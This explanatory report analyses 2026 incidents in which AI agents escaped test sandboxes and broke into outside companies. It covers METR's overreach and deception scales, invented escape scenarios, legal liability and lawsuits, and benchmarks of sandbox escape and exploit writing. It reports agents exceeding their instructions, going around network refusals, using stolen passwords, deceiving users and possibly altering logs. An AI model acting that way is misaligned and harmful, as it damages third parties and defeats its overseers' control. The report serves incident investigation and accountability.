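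These methods were built for faults rather than attacks. INES excludes malicious acts, and the NRC's precursor programme leaves out security-related reports. Unlike a broken pump, an agent may try one barrier after another. If a barrier fails once in a hundred tries and an agent can make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, because a sound barrier stays sound however often an agent tests it. Still, a simple count of layers will overstate the protection against a persistent agent.

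AI laboratories would also find the NRC's calculations hard to adopt, because they depend on detailed risk models of each plant, and the laboratories would have to build such models from very little operating history. Counting barriers is practical now, and even a rough count is more informative than the usual division into incidents that did harm and hazards that might have. *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, shows how little that division can convey. The entry, which software generated from news coverage, labels the case a hazard because no harm had occurred, although its own summary mentions breaches at other companies. It also states that no agents left OpenAI's network, which conflicts with OpenAI's account of what happened in July.

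### METR's scales for overreach and deception

Unlike these methods, METR's online catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, rates what the agent did, using two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives examples of overreach, such as breaking out of a sandbox and using resources the agent wasn't meant to have, and of deception, such as lying to users and erasing evidence.

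Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. They range from staying within the task to resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. In mid-2026 the catalogue held 44 incidents, of which 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

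These counts are not rates. METR drew 18 incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 24 came from public documents, and two came from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the public ones, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which partly reflects how much Anthropic publishes.

Neither scale uses an exploit's novelty as a criterion. But within each tier, a Claude model ranks overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human, so finding an unknown flaw would usually rank above using an open connection, even if both agents were equally aware of breaking the rules. The overreach score therefore partly reflects capability as well as propensity.

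The word "knowingly" is harder to apply. Anthropic had to withdraw its claims about what its models believed, and a grader who accepted Mythos 5's statements that everything was simulated would score its overreach too low. Investigators can reduce this problem by recording the evidence available to the agent separately from the agent's description of it.

### A record for each step

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has also proposed that a full investigation cover the conditions and safeguards at the time, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone, and whether training had reinforced the behaviour. METR also wants someone to check that the planned repairs address the causes. Wijk and colleagues answered seven similar questions about Hugging Face, none of which was about whether the exploits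 were new. That is reasonable for a study of behaviour, but someone also has to record the weaknesses the agent exploited.

A record with one entry for each step of the attack chain can hold both. In two invented incidents, a contractor gives the same agent a capture-the-flag exercise with a broken target and instructs it to stay on the exercise's own machines. Both times, the agent reaches a real freight company with the same name as the fictional target, logs in with a default password and copies 2,000 customer records before a download limit stops it. In the first incident, the contractor had left the test machine connected to the internet by mistake. In the second, network controls blocked the agent's connection, and it got out through a package server flaw that the server's maker didn't know about.

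| | Leaving by the open path | Leaving by the zero-day | Entering the company (both incidents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of weakness | A connection left on | An unknown software flaw | A default password |
| Who could have removed it? | The contractor | The maker; the contractor could have kept the server offline | The freight company |
| What did the instructions cover? | Only the exercise's machines were in scope | The same | The same |
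| What evidence showed it was out of scope? | Weak: an outside address answered | Strong: the controls had refused a connection | Strong: the login page gave a real company's address |
| What did the agent do next? | Searched for the target's name | The same | Copied 2,000 records |
| Which barriers remained? | The company's login and download limit | The same | The download limit |
| How did anyone find out? | Nobody noticed | The refusal was in a log that nobody read | The company saw the downloads three days later |

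The two exits differ in four of the seven rows, but the last column, where the harm happened, is identical for both. A rater using the INES approach would give both incidents the same basic score and might add a level to the first for poor procedures. The second might also get the extra level, because the contractor had relied on one server to keep the agent offline.

The fourth row matters most for judging the agent. In the second incident, the agent met an explicit refusal and went around it, which is stronger evidence of its willingness to break its bounds than the novelty of the flaw is. An agent that met the same refusal and then got out with a stolen password would look just as bad. The evidence against the agent with the open path would also have been strong if it had first read a notice forbidding internet use.

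A record like this can't be more reliable than the logs it draws on. Wijk and colleagues found that most of their transcripts were missing a little activity, often because a container had reset. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times and could check their method against only 20 exact ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to a cluster running Artifactory. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had significantly altered the messages, but they can't rule it out. Operators should therefore send logs somewhere the agents can't reach.

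Developers also need to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete records for an initial period and extend it when an investigation needs more time. In 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when they violated its usage policies. Anthropic's own incident from January 2026 came to light only in August, so a 30-day limit on test records would have erased the records of it by then.

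Investigators should also check summaries against the logs. The AI agents that Wijk and colleagues used for analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One reported that an agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code under an innocent-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

### Which repairs and tests differ?

After the open-path incident, the contractor should disconnect the machine and begin every future run by checking that outside connections fail. It should also find out who believed the machine was offline and why, and search earlier runs with the same settings for unnoticed intrusions. Anthropic did this kind of search when it reviewed its past tests.

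After the zero-day incident, the contractor has to report the flaw to the maker, whose other customers are exposed too. The contractor shouldn't simply block that one flaw and resume, as OpenAI did in July, because the server may contain others. It would be safer to give agents their software from a server with no route to the internet, so that another flaw in the server would not be enough for an agent to get online.

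The follow-up tests differ because each incident leaves a different question about the agent unanswered. Nobody saw whether the agent with the open path would have forced its way out if the path had been closed, so the contractor should rerun the exercise in a closed sandbox with a harmless planted weakness. The other agent has already shown that it would get around a refusal, but it is still uncertain how reliably it can find new flaws. To test this, fresh copies of the agent could attack the same version of the server while the testers record how many succeed and how much computing they use. The testers should also check whether anything in the training data described the flaw.

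The response to everything in the last column of the table is the same in both cases. The freight company needs to change its password and find out what the agent took. The contractor should repair the broken exercise, give the agent a way to abandon a task, and make sure somebody answers alerts. The developer can use resampling, as Anthropic did, on the moment before the login to see what makes the agent stop. It should also search its training records for episodes in which similar behaviour earned a reward. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models and search training data in this way.

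METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower first one, which could establish the basic facts sooner. The contractor could probably complete most of the table within days, but it would not yet know why the agent used a stranger's password. Closing the connection and patching the server would not stop the agent from using one again.

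## Does the operator's mistake reduce anyone else's share of the blame?

After a contractor closes an open connection or patches a server, somebody still has to answer for the break-in. People who argue about who is to blame often mean different things by the word. Moral fault depends on what someone knew, what they could have done and how much care they took. Legal liability is a duty to pay, or exposure to punishment, under a particular set of rules, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Engineers mostly want to know what to change to prevent the harm from happening again.

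An operator's mistake can reduce the damages others owe, but it does not by itself reduce their moral fault. A contractor can be fully at fault for leaving a connection on while a developer is fully at fault for training a model that attacks strangers. Damages have a fixed total, so if a court makes the contractor pay 30 per cent, the others pay less. The companies don't need to divide responsibility when choosing engineering fixes, and if two changes would each help, they should make both.

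The question only matters when the operator and the developer are separate organisations. OpenAI was both in the Hugging Face attack, so moving blame from one role to the other doesn't reduce its share. The roles were separate when a contractor ran Anthropic's tests, and when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, operated Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

### Three accounts of the fault, and two invented agents

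Two invented agents help test the accounts commentators have given. The knowing agent works on a machine that its operator has left online by mistake. Its instructions limit it to the exercise's own computers. It notes that a company's server is outside that limit, then breaks in with a default password. The mistaken agent works in a sandbox closed off from the internet, under instructions to attack anything on the exercise network. It exploits a previously unknown flaw in a package server, which it reasonably takes for one of the targets. The flaw lets it reach the same company's server, which looks just like the rest of the exercise, and it logs in with the same password.

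One account is that people left the systems open and the models obeyed. Forrester's *Four AI Escapes Just Redefined “Responsible AI”* says the models "did what they were told" and attributes the failure to their instructions and to how a vendor connected its machines. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, the security executive Aviv Nahum likewise blames "preventable security mistakes". Each invented agent fits only half of this account, because the knowing agent disobeyed and nobody had left the systems open to the mistaken one.

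The account also fits the real incidents less well than it did in July. The instructions did restrict how the model could reach an answer, and agents knew they were breaking them, although Forrester wrote that OpenAI had said nothing about how its model should do so.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks a model fails when it tries to escape, or tries to attack a system it should know is real, whether or not it succeeds. By this standard the knowing agent fails and the mistaken agent passes, even though the mistaken agent's exploit was more impressive. That seems the right verdict on the models. But "should know" matters, because an agent can be both sincere and careless. Mythos 5 concluded that the internet was simulated partly because the machines showed the correct year. If the mistaken agent had ignored a real company's address on the login page, its sincerity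 would excuse much less. Mowshowitz also faults the laboratories for their infrastructure and supervision.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) is more concerned with how developers describe their failures. She argues that OpenAI's first announcement turned a failure of control into an advertisement for a powerful product. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to sell them. In her view, the evidence shows "ordinary firms that cut corners", and Congress should regulate their testing rather than prepare for a machine uprising.

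Klonick wrote four weeks before OpenAI's technical report came out. Her conclusion that "someone left the door open" is too strong for the 9 July exit, which relied on an unknown flaw, but the report's account of the June alert supports her view of the company. Her warning about awe applies most directly to the mistaken agent, whose developer might be tempted to boast about the exploit. The knowing agent's developer would be tempted to say that the contractor left the connection on and the model is fine. A developer can use "zero-day" to advertise the model's ability or "misconfiguration" to protect its reputation for alignment.

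### What each party could have done

| Party | The knowing agent and the open path | The mistaken agent and the zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model to respect a limit it has understood | Warn operators that the model can find unknown flaws |
| Operator or evaluation contractor | Check that the machine is offline | Mark the exercise's boundary clearly; keep the server off the internet |
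| Maker of the package server | Nothing | Find or prevent the flaw |
| Company broken into | Change the default password | Change the default password |
| Model | Stop at the limit | Little, unless it overlooked evidence |

"Blame" in the last row can only mean a fault in the model's training or dispositions. Nobody can fine a model or make it compensate a victim, and retraining repairs a model rather than punishing it. The developer is therefore responsible for a faulty disposition, because it chose the training. For example, Anthropic decided to leave certain alignment tasks out of Mythos 5's training. Its contractor had no part in that decision, and the open connection does not excuse the decision.

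The operator's mistake reduces the model's fault when it deprives the model of information. The false statement in Anthropic's prompts partly excuses its models' first contact with an outside system, but it doesn't excuse what Opus 4.7 did after it recognised that the company was real.

The contractor shares the mistake with its client, and either of them could have prevented it by checking. A contract can settle which of them bears the cost, but it can't bind the third parties whose systems the models entered. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the party that caused the harm also held the main record of it and reviewed that record only after an outside event. The firm advises companies to ask whether their agreements entitle them to notice of an incident that begins in a vendor's environment.

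With this many parties involved, each can blame another, which the AI researcher Kate Crawford calls "accountability laundering" (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *'Going rogue'*). Sharing the blame can also leave the engineering unchanged. In SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck argues that "a model's own judgment is not a containment control." That is good advice for whoever builds the next sandbox, but it doesn't mean the developer can neglect the model's judgement, which was the only safeguard between an open connection and a company with a weak password.

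### Can a human intruder blame the open door?

Courts have long dealt with people who got into badly protected computers. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what is authorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose, and the Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Act. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a part of it, whatever their motive. The Court did not decide whether a gate has to be technical, such as a password, or whether a written rule is enough.

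Andrew Auernheimer's case came closer to an open path. In 2010 he and a partner collected about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners from AT&T. They sent guessed identification numbers to its website, which returned the matching addresses without asking for a password. A New Jersey jury convicted Auernheimer, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because the trial had taken place in the wrong state, so the court never decided whether the access was illegal. It did say in a footnote that prosecutors had not shown that the pair got past any password or other technical barrier.

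Under section 202a of the German Criminal Code, gaining unauthorised access to data is an offence only if the data is specially protected against such access and the intruder overcomes that protection. In 2021 a programmer who was investigating a fault for a customer of the software company Modern Solution found a password stored as readable text in the company's program. The password opened a database with information on about 700,000 shoppers. The local court in Jülich at first refused to try him because it considered the data to lack special protection. A higher court in Aachen ruled that the password counted as special protection despite being poorly secured, and in January 2024 the Jülich court fined him €3,000.

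British law has no such requirement. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, prosecutors have to prove that the intruder knew the access was unauthorised, however easy it was to get in. If the two invented agents were people, this test would distinguish them by what they knew. They would be alike under the German barrier requirement, because both used the same password, but German law also requires intent.

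None of these rules depends on whether the weakness was new. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, notes that a human who knowingly used an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would commit a crime. Someone who guessed a password generally would too. An intruder may have a defence if there was no barrier, but usually not if the barrier was just weak or had a known flaw. Most of the logins in the 2026 incidents, which used leaked credentials or weak passwords, would count as passing a closed gate. The Modal customer's application required no login, so it is closer to AT&T's website, but the agents took over the container, which goes well beyond reading what a site returns to anyone who asks.

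In these incidents, different people also controlled the way out of the sandbox and the way into the database. Anthropic's contractor opened the way out by misconfiguring the sandbox, but it had no power to authorise anyone to enter a third company's database. The misconfiguration is therefore not a defence to a charge of unauthorised access, and only a missing barrier at the company itself could be.

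### When the intruder isn't a legal person

An agent can't be a defendant, so a prosecutor has to show that a person or company had the necessary intent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish write in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that no court has decided how to do this when an AI system causes the intrusion. But they see a possible case under a CFAA clause covering anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it switches off safeguards and tests a hacking model on a network with a link to the internet.

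That theory has a gap, because the clause requires the access to be intentional even if the damage is only reckless, and OpenAI had built a sandbox to prevent such access. Cohen and colleagues cite Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across the early internet in 1988. An appeals court upheld his conviction although he had not meant to cause damage, but he did mean his program to enter other people's computers. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, and suggests that negligence fits the facts better.

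Courts could instead treat what the agent appears to have known as something the company knew. This would be risky, because the company's guilt would then depend on its model's written reasoning, which Anthropic found to be a poor guide to what its models had registered. The agent's notes would count against the company if they suggested it knew it was breaking its bounds, and would help the company's defense if they suggested a mistake. Developers would also have a reason to train models not to write down their doubts.

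The existing decisions on agents don't settle this question. On 5 August 2026 a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a CFAA claim over Perplexity's shopping agents, which had entered customers' accounts. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* adds that those agents were acting for human users, whereas nobody sent OpenAI's to Hugging Face. In Britain, Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in the 1990 Act and raises the question of whether recklessly or negligently releasing a harmful system should be an offence.

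Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred civil defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including arguments about foreseeability and the fault of other parties, so a laboratory could argue that its contractor was at fault.

### Foreseeable mistakes and foreseeable discoveries

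Negligence does not require intent. The injured party has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Foreseeability matters throughout, because reasonable people guard only against harm they could have expected.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as an inequality. A defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

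Suppose checking whether a test machine is really offline costs $200, and an intrusion would cost a stranger $1 million. Skipping the check is careless if the chance that it would prevent an intrusion is more than 1 in 5,000. Misconfigurations are common and the check is cheap, so an operator will rarely have a good excuse for skipping it.

Keeping agents away from a package server with internet access is more expensive. Suppose it costs $2 million and the possible loss is $100 million, the amount Hugging Face has demanded from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. (That loss has not been proven.) The precaution is then worth taking if it lowers the chance of the loss by more than 2 percentage points. A few years ago an operator could have argued that an agent was much less likely than that to find an unknown flaw in a mature commercial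 product. OpenAI could hardly argue this on 7 July, eleven days after its agents had found one in the same product.

Nobody could have predicted the particular flaw that the agents used next, but the law doesn't usually require that. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. A court could similarly accept that no one foresaw a certain bug in Artifactory and still find that an escape through some bug was foreseeable. As agents get better at finding flaws, it becomes harder to excuse an escape on the grounds that the flaw was unknown.

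Courts generally hold that another party's act does not break the chain of causation if the danger of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. This rule would apply if a developer blamed the contractor's mistake or the victim's poor password. Weak passwords are so common that anyone testing a hacking agent has to expect them.

Other people's mistakes can still reduce what a defendant pays. Suppose the hacked company loses $1 million, and a court assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the developer, 30 per cent to the contractor and 20 per cent to the company for its default password. Where the law reduces damages in proportion to fault, the company recovers $800,000. In some places it can collect the full $800,000 from either defendant, and the two defendants then divide the cost between themselves. A negligence claim may fail altogether, however, because American courts often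 refuse such claims between strangers when the losses are purely financial, as they may be after an intrusion.

Under strict liability, it would hardly matter how the agent broke its bounds. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not known about the shafts, and his contractors had carelessly failed to block them. The English courts still held him liable, because he had kept something on his land that was likely to cause harm if it escaped. Under the same rule, a laboratory could not avoid liability by pointing to an unknown flaw or a contractor's error. But English judges have since narrowed the rule, and American courts reserve a similar one for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, so extending it to software agents would be a considerable step.

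### Moving responsibility to the software maker

Software makers commonly disclaim liability in their licences, which leaves customers to bear the losses from flaws. Since 2023 CISA and its foreign partners have argued for products that are secure by design, because a maker can remove a flaw or a dangerous setting once for everybody, while thousands of customers can't all be relied on to protect themselves. The agencies want makers to eliminate whole classes of flaw and to ship products with secure settings already on. Customers would then need a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of relaxing each setting, instead of the usual hardening guide.

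Under this argument, the vendor is responsible for some apparent operator mistakes. For example, the login bypass in Artifactory's default configuration exposed customers who had not changed any settings. But an operator that turned on Anonymous Access against JFrog's advice would be responsible for that choice.

A vendor may have been able to find a flaw it didn't know about, though a zero-day alone doesn't prove that the vendor was careless. Several of the Artifactory flaws allowed request forgery, a type of weakness engineers have understood for years. But OpenAI chose to use Artifactory to help contain its agents, which limits the argument for blaming the vendor.

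European law is placing more responsibility on vendors. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, requires makers to sell digital products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and, in general, with secure default settings. Whether a flaw is new matters under this law, because a flaw that nobody knew about at the time of sale doesn't breach the rule on known vulnerabilities.

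The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. An outside operator's mistake doesn't reduce the vendor's liability to the injured person, because the directive keeps that liability the same when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. Fault by the injured person can reduce it.

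A maker can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The maker's own knowledge does not matter, so this defence will be harder to use for bugs that a publicly available AI model can find.

The directive would have done little for the victims of 2026, even if it had applied in time. Only individuals can claim under it, mainly for injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted personal data. Hugging Face is a company, and the model that did most of the damage was never on the market. Someone whose private records an agent only read would probably have to use data-protection law instead.

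In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. Florida sued OpenAI for negligence and strict liability on 1 June 2026 (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026), but that case concerns ChatGPT and predates the attack on Hugging Face.

### Claims and official action

Soon after the July disclosures, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They also called on OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

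On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly caused unauthorised access to Hugging Face's computers, in violation of California's hacking statute. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST invokes section 1714.46 to rule out the defence that the agents acted alone, and quotes OpenAI's description of the suit as "completely without merit".

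LASST was not itself hacked, but it argues that the incident diverted its work and resources. It sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST wants an injunction and relies partly on OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

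LASST's difficulty is proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly". It alleges that the company's staff had "actual knowledge" or were wilfully blind, which roughly means that they avoided confirming what they strongly suspected. Its best evidence is the decision to let the June run continue. OpenAI can answer that it blocked the flaw it knew about before resuming its tests. That might not amount to reasonable care, but it weakens the argument that the company knew its agents would attack a stranger.

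California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI the day LASST sued and filed his own suit on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, restitution, and changes to OpenAI's practices.

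Bonta cites the models' ability to find new vulnerabilities as one reason OpenAI should have expected trouble. This is the opposite of the effect that worried Klonick. When a company impresses customers by announcing that its agents discover zero-days, it also gives a plaintiff evidence that it could have foreseen an escape.

OpenAI's spokesman responded that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. But following common practice is only a limited defence to negligence. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for sailing without working radios, even though most tugs had none, because an entire industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If every laboratory knows that its agents may break out,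 each has more reason to prepare for it.

In November, a separate group of non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. If a court accepted that, a developer would be at fault for running such agents without adequate control, whether they got out through a contractor's open connection or an unknown flaw. None of the three suits names Irregular or JFrog as a defendant, although California's allows for up to a hundred unnamed defendants.

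## How well can agents exploit known weaknesses, and how well can they find new ones?

Whether an operator should foresee an escape through an unknown flaw depends on how good agents are at finding such flaws. Researchers have measured this, but more often they have tested whether an agent can use a weakness that someone else has already found. In a zero-day attack, the agent has to discover a flaw and then turn it into a working exploit, and the second step can be harder. To attack through a misconfiguration or a published flaw, the agent has to recognise the weakness and use it, often by a documented method.

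### Breaking out of containers

In March 2026, Marchand and colleagues released their benchmark SandboxEscapeBench, which has 18 container tasks. The planted weaknesses include misconfigurations, excessive privileges and published flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, which containers share with their host). The agent gets a command line inside the container and is told to escape, but not what the weakness is.

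Each model tried every task five times, with up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes) per attempt. Experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need. The largest models usually escaped in tasks at levels 1 and 2, which should take a specialist less than half an hour. At level 3, the two best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts. No model solved any task at level 4 or 5. Many attempts cost about $1.

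GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27 per cent of its attempts, compared with 50 per cent for the older GPT-5. It gave up early in 92 per cent of its failures and often questioned whether it was authorised. Its low score may therefore reflect reluctance as well as lack of skill.

Success on these tasks doesn't show that a model can discover new flaws, because every weakness already had a working exploit. Marchand and colleagues chose known weaknesses so they could compare models against a fixed standard. The agent still had to work out which known weakness was present. To measure how much this step affected success, the team told some agents which weakness it was. The hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5 once it had enough tokens.

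Within about two months, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once in five attempts. It failed 14 times, and the sandbox crashed during each of those attempts. If it made all 90 planned attempts, it succeeded in 84 per cent of them. The newer models had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the original limit, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Turning a given flaw into an exploit

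*CyberGym* (2025) uses 1,507 published flaws from 188 software projects. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the vulnerable code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' scores rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026. The test measures how well agents reproduce vulnerabilities, since they are told what to look for, though Anthropic describes it as a test of finding them. Some agents also came across other flaws, including 34 that were previously unknown.

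*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face, starts a step later, with an input that already triggers the flaw. The agent has to develop that input into an exploit that runs code with privileges the agent shouldn't have. The 898 tasks cover 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and 193 in the Linux kernel. In the main experiment, agents had two hours per task, and the researchers switched off standard software defences and the developers' safety filters. An AI judge then checked whether the agent had used the flaw it was given.

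| Model | Flags captured through any flaw | Exploits of the supplied flaw | Exploits that still worked with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Mythos Preview had the best result, solving 157 of the 898 tasks, or 17 per cent. That rate understates what it could do, because some of the tasks are impossible and it was still solving new ones when the team extended the time limit to six hours. Opus 4.7 and Gemini often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was unusable, so their scores also depend on persistence.

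Even a published flaw can be hard to exploit on a well-defended machine. The standard defences stopped about 70 per cent of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than 80 per cent of GPT-5.5's, although the agents had a known flaw to start from in every case.

GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its flags, and Mythos Preview 69, through a flaw other than the one supplied. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it concluded that the supplied flaw was useless and searched the program for another. These other flaws weren't necessarily previously unknown, since the programs were old versions and the agents may have known about their published flaws. But the result shows that being given a flaw isn't always easier than searching for one, because an agent that can search freely can pick the weakest point it finds, while ExploitGym requires it to use the supplied flaw.

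### Searching for unreported flaws

Carlini and colleagues tested discovery more directly. They ran models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run, from level 1 (a basic crash) to level 5 (complete control over what the program did next). Claude Opus 4.6 reached level 2 about 100 times and level 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5, or only about one in 700 runs. All ten were in fully patched software, so no existing update would have protected the operator.

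Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at using them. Anthropic reported 112 bugs that the model had found in Firefox, all of them real. But when Opus 4.6 tried to turn the flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. An agent like Opus 4.6 could therefore find zero-days and still be unable to attack anyone with most of them. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced a working exploit 181 times. But Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines and could not produce a working exploit for it.

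Results from *CVE-Bench*, the test of attacks on web applications, support the same conclusion for weaker agents. Marchand and colleagues report that agents succeeded 13 per cent of the time with a description of the flaw and 10 per cent without one. The benchmark has only 40 flaws, so the exact gap isn't reliable, but finding the flaw was evidently not those agents' main difficulty.

### Three attempts on one virtual machine

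Most studies look at known and new flaws in different programs, which makes the two hard to compare. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes a small experiment that used the same agent and goal throughout. Dinaburg works for the security company Trail of Bits, which had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. Trail of Bits and OpenAI also run a joint programme to repair open-source software (OpenAI, *Patch the Planet*, 2026).

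Dinaburg told the agent to break out of a virtual machine on his computer and read a flag. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer with its own operating system, and engineers generally consider it a stronger barrier than a container. Because the agent was following instructions, the experiment measures its capability, not its willingness to break the rules.

- On the first attempt, the agent found within about an hour that the host computer lacked the fix for a flaw published a few weeks earlier. No public exploit existed, so it wrote one, which froze the computer. Dinaburg counts this as an escape because he has no doubt that the agent would have got it working, but strictly speaking it had not yet got out.
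- Dinaburg then installed every kernel update that his version of Linux offered. The agent escaped by combining two flaws that the makers of the affected component had fixed, but whose fixes had not reached his version. One of them had no CVE number.
- Finally he rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source code. The agent escaped again, this time with three flaws that were new when it found them, plus an old one that nobody had recognised as a security problem.

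The agent worked for about 12 hours in the longest phase and needed little help beyond restarts when it froze the computer. It turned to new flaws only after Dinaburg had removed the easier options. If he had stopped after the first attempt, an observer would have recorded a known vulnerability and might have concluded that the agent couldn't find new ones.

This was one researcher with one computer, so it doesn't yield a success rate. He had also turned off some protections against processor flaws, but the agent failed to exploit this. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026), a September news report, adds that Firecracker, a virtual machine program built to expose less to attackers, provided some containment but still had vulnerabilities.

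Many operators are probably closer to Dinaburg's first two set-ups than to his third. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined five products for isolating code written by AI. A fix for the underlying software was usually ready on the day a flaw became public, but the products took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt such fixes. An agent in one of the slower products could exploit a publicly known flaw without having to find a new one.

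### Thousands of findings and few fixes

By 9 November, the CVE Program had published 93,450 CVE numbers in 2026, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, could credit 442 of them (about 0.5 per cent) to Anthropic. The total includes flaws people found without AI, so it doesn't measure how much agents discovered.

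Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
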